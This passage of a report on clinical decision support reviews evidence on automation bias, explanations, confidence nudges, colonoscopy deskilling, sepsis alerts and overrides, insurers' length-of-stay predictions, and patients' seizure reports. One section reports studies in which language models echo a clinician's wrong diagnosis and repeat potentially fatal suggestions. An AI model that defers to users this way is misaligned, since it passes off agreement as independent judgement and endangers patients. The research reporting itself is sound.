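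Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

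Three physicians who did not know the group assignments marked the answers. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9 percent in the group given error-free advice and 73.3 percent in the group given advice with planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. The second group's figure includes the three cases in which its advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice.

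Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads clinicians whatever its source. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, specifies only two groups, so the trial cannot settle this. A third group could have received the same wrong recommendations, presented as a human colleague's opinion. If those physicians had done better, the difference would be evidence of automation bias, but if they had done equally badly, bad advice in general would explain the result.

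A group with no advice is needed to separate the harm caused by the errors from the loss of useful help. If physicians working alone would have been right in 75 percent of the flawed cases, then 15 points of the fall from about 90 to 62 percent would be the loss of useful help, and only 13 would be harm from the errors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with most of the comparisons needed. Intensive-care doctors in the UK chose drug and fluid doses with no advice, with information about other doctors' choices, with an AI recommendation, and with an AI recommendation plus an explanation.

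Some evidence already supports the reply. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. But even if people trust machines no more than colleagues, a program's error can reach more clinicians than a colleague's, because the program can repeat it to everyone who uses it.

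These experiments also don't measure the overall effect of using software. The software was wrong on 30 percent of the later mammograms and half of one group's written cases, far more than a hospital should tolerate. The experiments show what happens when the software fails, but a hospital also needs to know how often it fails.

### Explanations and confidence ratings

An obvious remedy is to show clinicians why the software reached its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study, which the US agency AHRQ recorded on PSNet as *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Hospital clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them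 without. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73 percent. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports these results with it:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9 percent | 77.4 percent |
| Biased model | 61.7 percent | 63.9 percent |

The explanations raised accuracy with the biased model by only 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients, so they may not have been looking for it. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera and colleagues pointed out that deferring to a model may still benefit patients in settings where the model performs well.

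Later studies give little reason to expect more from explanations of this kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The second increase was not statistically significant. The review also describes a study in which one type of explanation scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts, and greater trust is useful only if the software is reliable.

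*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a better result, but the study included only cases where the advice was correct. An explanation that only made people more likely to follow advice would have raised their accuracy in that study, but would lower it whenever the advice was wrong. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations made after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

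Another remedy is to tell clinicians how far to trust a particular recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received a nudge, meaning a prompt that influences a choice without restricting it. The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average from three language models of different families.

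Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is the best evidence so far for a remedy against wrong advice from a language model, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the benefit, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and cannot show which recommendation is wrong. Physicians in the nudge group received both, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

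The light may work less well outside an experiment. Other models' answers can easily differ from an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may be less likely to differ from an error ChatGPT makes by itself, because models trained on similar texts could make the same one. Errors should also be rarer in practice, which makes warnings less reliable. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89 percent of red lights are justified. If only 5 percent are wrong, 30 percent of red lights are justified, and physicians might ignore the light or reject good advice because of it.

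### Judging first, and models that echo the clinician

Clinicians can also record their own diagnosis before they see the software's. This keeps them from anchoring on the output, and it lets a hospital see who changed their diagnosis and whether the new one was better. But clinicians still have to work out which diagnosis is right when the two differ. Hayden's students all ranked the diagnoses before they used the chatbot, and 26 still became less accurate. Clinicians who have committed to an answer may also dismiss a better one.

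A clinician who judges first and then types that judgement into a language model can also sway the model, as happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models at different reasoning settings, 21 versions in all, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version analysed the cases alone, then again after receiving a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps. The researchers told it to do its own analysis both times.

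After the models received an expert's reasoning, the share of runs in which at least three of their diagnoses matched the expert's rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. The expert's input also made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis in their list. Some of that gain may come from copying, because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis.

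When the researchers gave the models a clinician's list that omitted the correct diagnosis, the models became 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. GPT-4o's rate fell most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. The misleading input also contained next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, and experts graded each one's potential harm. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 11 percent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

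A clinician may therefore mistake an echo for a second opinion. In a further test, the researchers argued with the models about the diagnosis, sometimes for the correct answer and sometimes for a plausible wrong one:

| | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 percent | 97 percent |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26 to 28 percent | 6 to 7 percent |

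Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio. The ratio is about 1.03 for GPT-4o, so when that model switched to the clinician's view, this was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The ratio is around 4 for GPT-5 with reasoning, which rejected most good corrections but gave the clinician some reason to feel more confident when it did switch.

The clinicians' arguments in these tests were scripted, the models may have encountered some of the published cases in training, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, the results suggest having an easily swayed model give its analysis before the clinician enters any opinion, which Lopez and colleagues call a "model-first" workflow. The clinician can still judge first by writing down a diagnosis where the model cannot see it, then comparing it with the model's analysis.

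Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement to the query that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. Misleading input had reduced how often GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis, from 75.5 to 65.1 percent, and the statement eliminated this drop. The statement did not reduce the benefit of expert input, so a hospital could add it to every query instead of relying on clinicians to recognise when they are wrong. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

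Running the model repeatedly worked better against those. When the researchers kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the models' average repetition of potentially fatal suggestions fell from 32.1 to 5.3 percent. The same filter removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions. (Patients can sway models too, as a later section explains.)

### What training can do

Training is popular because it requires no change to the software, but its effect on reliance is largely unknown. The planted errors misled physicians even after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial in which all 60 physicians had been trained. To measure the effect, researchers would have to assign training at random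 and then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

The content of training probably matters. A lecture can teach doctors that models make mistakes, but it can't identify which of their recommendations are wrong. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining coursework with practice cases and teacher-led discussion, which would at least let students find out when a chatbot had made their answers worse. For handling wrong recommendations on a busy ward, there is better evidence for warnings attached to those recommendations than for training. Recording independent answers protects against one answer echoing another and makes errors easier to study later.

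### Loss of skill

Software may also affect how well clinicians work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Software that highlights possible growths raised this rate by about 8 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials.

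*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the endoscopist had the software. The researchers compared only unaided examinations, from about three months before and three months after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

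The earlier and later patients differed, so the software may not have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. After the researchers adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. Seasonal changes or other developments at the centres could also have contributed.

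It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost unchanged at about 0.06 per examination. Endoscopists found cancer in six patients before the change and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but there is no sign in them that endoscopists missed more of the most dangerous growths.

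van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggested that endoscopists may redirect their attention to other tasks when software reliably takes over part of the search. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills that staff need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

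A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

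| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The software helped only the inexperienced endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may have been reluctant to use it effectively, which would be under-reliance. Some found its sound signal disturbing. Experienced endoscopists may also have needed the software less.

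The trial is not a direct replication, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of vigilance may therefore last only while people expect the software's help. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Among experienced endoscopists, the results were compatible with anything from 24 percent lower odds of detection to 12 percent higher.

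Two other studies are more reassuring but inconclusive. In Okumura and colleagues' single-centre study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 examinations over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), endoscopists who already had high detection rates continued to improve in unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. However, ordinary experience gained over the three years could have masked a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with the software later performed better, but it included only six people.

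Hospitals can take precautions before researchers agree on the cause. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits should begin before a hospital introduces the software. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28 percent of examinations before they have the software, and afterwards in 30 percent with it and 22 percent without it. Audits begun only after its introduction would show a gain of 8 percentage points, but would not show that the detection rate had risen only 2 points with the software and fallen 6 points without it.

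## When an alert or rule takes the decision from the clinician

In the experiments on reliance, clinicians were free to accept or reject the software's advice, but at work they often have less freedom. A hospital protocol may require a nurse to take set steps as soon as an alert appears, and an insurer may stop paying for a patient's care on roughly the date a program predicted. A clinician who disagrees then needs both a good reason and the power to act on it.

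### From information to automatic action

Hospitals can give the same alert very different degrees of force. In this example, the software warns that a patient may have sepsis.

| Degree of force | What happens after the alert | What a clinician must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A risk score appears in the record | Nothing |
| Recommendation | A message advises blood cultures and antibiotics | Choose something else |
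| Default | The orders appear on screen, ready to send | Remove them |
| Default with reasons | The same orders appear, with a box for explaining any refusal | Remove them and justify it in writing |
| Mandatory protocol | Staff must start treatment | Get permission, or break the rule |
| Automatic action | The software sends the orders itself | Notice, and cancel them in time |

The AMA's scheme from the first section classifies software by how much it does without a clinician, but the degrees in this table depend mostly on the hospital's rules. For example, a plain risk score becomes binding once a hospital requires staff to treat everyone who scores above a certain number.

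Advice can also become an order without any change to the software or the written policy. Suppose a nurse can accept an alert with one click, but declining it takes five minutes because the nurse must reach a doctor and write a note. Declining twenty false alerts in a shift would take 100 minutes, so on a short-staffed ward the nurse will accept most of them. Managers create similar pressure if they rank doctors by the share of alerts they follow, because following a wrong alert counts as much as following a right one. Audits also push clinicians to follow alerts if they examine every missed case of sepsis but no needless treatments.

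Colleagues can add to the pressure. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes research by Madeleine Clare Elish on a sepsis alert system that gave staff no way to know why it had flagged a patient. Staff made up their own explanations, and one nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. One doctor advised coworkers to trust the system, saying it was probably smarter than clinicians.

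### How good the sepsis alerts are

Hospitals want sepsis alerts because delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies that link each hour's delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent results and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 it cites from Epic's own studies.

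Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it would not change the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

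In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its use in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model flagged 60 percent of sepsis cases before they met the definition of sepsis.

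| Health system | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13 percent | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26 percent | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25 percent | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20 percent | 4.2 hours |

The original model's positive predictive value at the same sensitivity was only 7 to 14 percent, so the revision is a clear improvement. But one hospital should not copy another's rule, because if Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would detect fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

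These percentages count each patient once. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but would not make the remaining ones much more accurate. A rule that depends on alerts also does nothing for patients the model misses. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the definition within the first hour and before a blood count was available, when the model cannot give a reliable score.

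Wong and colleagues did not study whether the revised model saved lives. The evidence for a competing system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), includes data on treatment. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it.

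The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians probably confirm alerts fastest when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and would have treated those patients quickly without an alert. The alert may therefore have caused only part of the difference. The system also let clinicians confirm or dismiss each alert, so the result is not evidence for requiring them to follow alerts.

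### Nurses who thought the alert was wrong

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert, and she needed a physician's approval to override it. Her doubt was reasonable, whichever model her hospital used. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's original model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients.

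Another nurse, Adam Hart, was helping in an emergency department when an alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Scientific American reports that the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not remove the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician then intervened, according to AI Incident Database's *Nurses*, which places the episode at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada.

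Both accounts come from the nurses themselves, and we can't tell from them how often such conflicts happen. The nurses objected for different reasons. Beebe thought her patient probably did not have sepsis. Hart objected because the standard treatment was unusually dangerous for his patient, whether or not she had sepsis. An alert that was always right about sepsis would have resolved Beebe's objection but not Hart's.

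### Insurers' predictions of when care should end

An insurer can overrule a doctor by refusing to pay, because few patients can afford weeks in a nursing home themselves. The best-known dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance for older people, and nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

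Industry critic Wendell Potter's article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. Even if the target applied to the average stay, staff who allowed one patient extra days would have had to shorten other patients' stays.

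A target like this also makes the program look accurate, because most patients will leave around the predicted day if payment ends then. Even a correct forecast of the typical stay doesn't show what a particular patient needs. If a program predicts the median stay of similar patients, about half of them stayed longer.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) sets out their allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of the claims review it had promised, and that members overpaid for their insurance as a result. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer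 to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations except where it states otherwise.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement or whether its predictions were wrong. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach-of-contract claims to continue, ruling that federal law did not bar them. Those claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised its members, so the plaintiffs might win without proving that the program was inaccurate.

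In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built the program and whether it intended it to replace doctors, but refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The judge also noted that a 2024 Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The court did not make this finding itself, and the timing alone does not prove that the program caused the increase.

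In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). She expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In her September *Scheduling Order* (2026), she extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the timetable may slip. She also let UnitedHealth add a defence that limits court challenges to prices filed with a regulator.

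The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90 percent figure cannot be applied to all denials.

Official figures have the same limitation. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, not how long patients could stay. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) gives the results for 19 companies in June 2024. The companies denied 12 percent of requests. Patients or providers appealed 18 percent of the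 denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

So out of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 17 and upheld one, and nobody appealed the other 82. If every reversed denial was wrong, anywhere from 17 to 99 percent of all denials could have been wrong. Even the lowest figure is worrying for patients who need care at once. naviHealth handled about half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, according to DistilINFO, but these figures do not show which denials a program influenced. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) describes insurers' objections to the report.

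Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. A case against Cigna concerns software for denying medical claims in batches, not predictions of length of stay. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people.

### How much contrary evidence justifies an override

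A hospital can calculate how strong a clinician's contrary evidence should be to justify overriding a sepsis alert. Suppose missing a case of sepsis does ten times as much harm as treating a patient without it. By the formula in the section on deference, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9 percent (odds of 0.1).

If the alert is right 12 percent of the time, the odds of sepsis after an alert are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.136. The clinician's evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, so an override is justified when

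0.136 × likelihood ratio < 0.1

which means a likelihood ratio below about 0.73. Suppose that 40 percent of flagged patients with sepsis are alert and eating normally, compared with 60 percent of flagged patients without it. Seeing this in a patient has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, which lowers the probability of sepsis from 12 to about 8 percent. The clinician should not treat on the strength of the alert, although the evidence against sepsis is modest. (Both percentages have to come from flagged patients, because the score may already reflect some of what the clinician sees.)

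If the alert is right half the time, the same observation lowers the probability of sepsis only to 40 percent, so treatment is still worthwhile. To justify overriding the alert, a clinician would need a finding with a likelihood ratio below 0.1, such as one present in 5 percent of flagged patients with sepsis and 60 percent of flagged patients without it.

| Alert is right | Override justified by a likelihood ratio below |
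|---|---|
| 12 percent of the time | 0.73 |
| 20 percent (MetroHealth) | 0.40 |
| 26 percent (Oregon) | 0.28 |
| 50 percent | 0.10 |

How much evidence staff need to override one of these alerts should depend on how often the alert is correct. If they need overwhelming evidence to override an alert that is usually wrong, they will treat many patients needlessly, but if modest doubt is enough to override one that is right half the time, they will miss cases. A hospital that replaces Epic's original model with the revised one should therefore reconsider its protocol too. At the original model's lowest predictive value, 7 percent, an alert would not justify treatment even without contrary evidence.

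The threshold also depends on the treatment. For Hart's patient, suppose that a large dose of fluids would do half as much harm as missing sepsis. Fluids would then be worthwhile only if the probability of sepsis were above 33 percent, so an alert that is right 12 percent of the time would not justify them. If a blood test would do only a hundredth of the harm of a missed case, it would be worthwhile above about 1 percent. A hospital could sensibly make the blood test mandatory after every alert and leave the decision about fluids to the clinician.

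### The case for binding rules

A binding rule can save time, because a nurse can start treatment at night without waiting for a doctor to agree. It also makes care more consistent, because a patient's treatment depends less on who is on duty. Clinicians who are free to override a rule may also do so badly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that people who may depart from a formula tend to see too many cases as rare exceptions that justify ignoring it.

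Little direct evidence shows how often clinicians are right to override sepsis alerts. The validation studies tested the model's predictions, not clinicians' responses to them. The TREWS comparison grouped dismissed alerts with late and unanswered ones, so it cannot show which dismissals were justified. The number of overrides does not show this either. If an alert is right 12 percent of the time, a doctor who dismissed every one would be right about the diagnosis in 88 percent of cases but would leave every flagged patient with sepsis untreated.

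A hospital can still work out how accurate clinicians' overrides must be to do better than following every alert. Suppose 120 of 1,000 alerts are correct, and a missed case again does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment.

| | Staff follow every alert | Good overrides | Poor overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless treatments | 880 | 280 | 280 |
| Patients with sepsis left untreated | 0 | 30 | 70 |
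| Total harm, in needless treatments | 880 | 580 | 980 |

In both override columns, clinicians correctly reject 600 false alerts. They still do better than the binding rule if they also reject 30 true alerts, but worse if they reject 70. The break-even point is 60 true alerts among 660 overrides, or one in 11, the same 9 percent as the treatment threshold. If more than one in 11 overridden patients has sepsis, the overrides do more harm than good.

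This test applies to overrides as a group. A clinician who correctly puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 8 percent is right to override, but about 8 in 100 such patients will have it. If the hospital reviews only those eight cases, good decisions will look like negligence, and staff will learn to treat everyone. Before learning the outcome, reviewers should judge each override on what the clinician knew at the time.

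### What a hospital has to record

To apply this test, a hospital has to record each alert's time, score and threshold, the model version, and what the clinician did. Clinicians who override an alert should give a short reason. If "dialysis patient" keeps appearing as a reason, the hospital should change the protocol so that nurses don't have to argue the same point each time. The reasons also help reviewers distinguish doubts about the diagnosis from concerns about the treatment.

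The hospital needs to record outcomes for three groups of patients: those whose alerts staff overrode, those whose alerts staff followed, and a sample of those the model never flagged. If it records only overrides, it will find the cases that clinicians wrongly dismissed, but not the patients harmed by needless treatment or the cases the model missed.

It is hard to establish whether an alert was correct, because clinicians' orders can affect whether a patient is counted as having the condition. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function had worsened around the time that staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may meet the definition and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that sepsis rates at their sites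 had not changed significantly after the new model was introduced. A hospital can check further by asking physicians to review a sample of records without seeing the alerts.

Performance can also change with the patients, staff habits or software. At Oregon, 6.4 percent of patients developed sepsis, and the model had a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 88 percent. If the sepsis rate fell to 2 percent and nothing else changed, the positive predictive value would fall from about 26 percent to 9 percent, and almost any contrary evidence would justify an override. A hospital should therefore recalculate these figures regularly and after every update, with separate figures for wards whose patients differ greatly.

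These records can show whether alerts and overrides are accurate, but not whether a binding rule improves patients' health. To test that, a hospital could introduce the rule on its wards in random order and compare deaths, treatment delays and complications such as fluid overload with those on wards where the alert is still only advice. It would be best to plan this before the rule takes effect. Wong and colleagues could not run both Epic models silently for comparison because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

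## What a patient's report can establish and a measurement cannot

The nurses who doubted sepsis alerts could point to a dialysis catheter or a diagnosis of leukaemia. A patient who contradicts a reading often has nothing to offer except their word, and how much it should count depends on what they are talking about. The woman of 68 with the fluttering heart might tell her doctor four kinds of thing:

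| Kind of report | What she might say | What could show that she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How it feels | My heart is fluttering and it frightens me | Almost nothing |
| What happened and when | It happens twice a week, for ten minutes | A recording or a witness |
| What caused it | It's the coffee | Tests, or a month without coffee |
| What she wants | I'd rather not take an anticoagulant | Almost nothing, though she may be mistaken about the drug |

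First-person authority is the special standing people have on what they feel and experience. The woman feels the fluttering, while everyone else has to infer it from her words and behaviour. She is only an ordinary witness to how often it happens, since she may be asleep or busy at the time. She has less evidence about the cause. She may have noticed that the fluttering follows coffee, which is useful evidence, but she cannot tell from the sensation what the chambers of her heart are doing.

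Patients also have less authority about past feelings than about present ones, so "it hurts now" is more reliable than "last month was worse than this month". Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman's *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996) compared patients' minute-by-minute ratings during a procedure with their later overall judgement. The later judgement reflected the worst moment and the last few minutes, while the procedure's length made little difference.

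The woman also knows best what she wants, apart from her right to refuse treatment, but her wish may rest on a factual mistake. If she refuses an anticoagulant because she thinks half of the patients who take it bleed, the doctor should correct the figure and ask her again.

### Seizures that patients miss

Patients' testimony about events is less dependable in epilepsy, because a seizure can remove the awareness a person needs to notice it. Doctors still rely mostly on patients' seizure counts when they adjust drugs or decide whether someone may drive. Researchers can check those counts with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity.

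Hoppe, Poepel and Elger (2007), in *Epilepsy*, monitored hospital inpatients by video and EEG. Pizarro, O'Sullivan and Walker (2023), in *How accurately do adult patients report their absence seizures?*, studied brief lapses of awareness. Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, used electrodes under the scalp to monitor people in their daily lives for up to 15 months. Nurse, French and colleagues (2026), in *Tonic–clonic seizures captured during ambulatory video-EEG are frequently unreported*, studied patients' convulsions at home, which most doctors would expect somebody to notice.

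| Patients | Recorded seizures | Share not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 91 inpatients (2007) | 582 | 55.5 percent |
| 22 inpatients with absence seizures (2023) | More than 400 | 74 percent |
| 10 people with electrodes under the scalp (2025) | 754 | 52 percent |
| 130 people with convulsions, mostly at home (2026) | 754 | 45 percent |

In the 2007 study, patients probably failed to report many seizures because they never noticed them. They failed to document 86 percent of seizures during sleep and 32 percent of those while awake. They missed 73 percent of focal seizures that impaired awareness but only 26 percent of those that left it intact. The researchers reminded a randomly chosen group every day to record their seizures, but this made no difference, as it probably would have if the patients had simply been careless.

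These averages are a poor guide to any one patient. In the study by Nurse and colleagues, 69 of the 130 people reported every convulsion, and 20 reported none. Viana and colleagues found one participant whose diary matched the recording almost perfectly and others whose diaries barely matched. To know how far to trust a particular diary, a doctor would have to compare it with a recording from the same patient.

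The accuracy of patients' reports also depends on how doctors ask for them. *Unseen yet overcounted* compared recordings from 234 monitoring studies with what patients had reported. Estimates of monthly seizure frequency on an intake form were too high by a median of about four seizures, while diaries differed from the recordings by a median of 0.01. Writing seizures down as they happen probably helps, but a diary's total can be correct only because its errors cancel out, as when someone misses five seizures and records five panic attacks as seizures.

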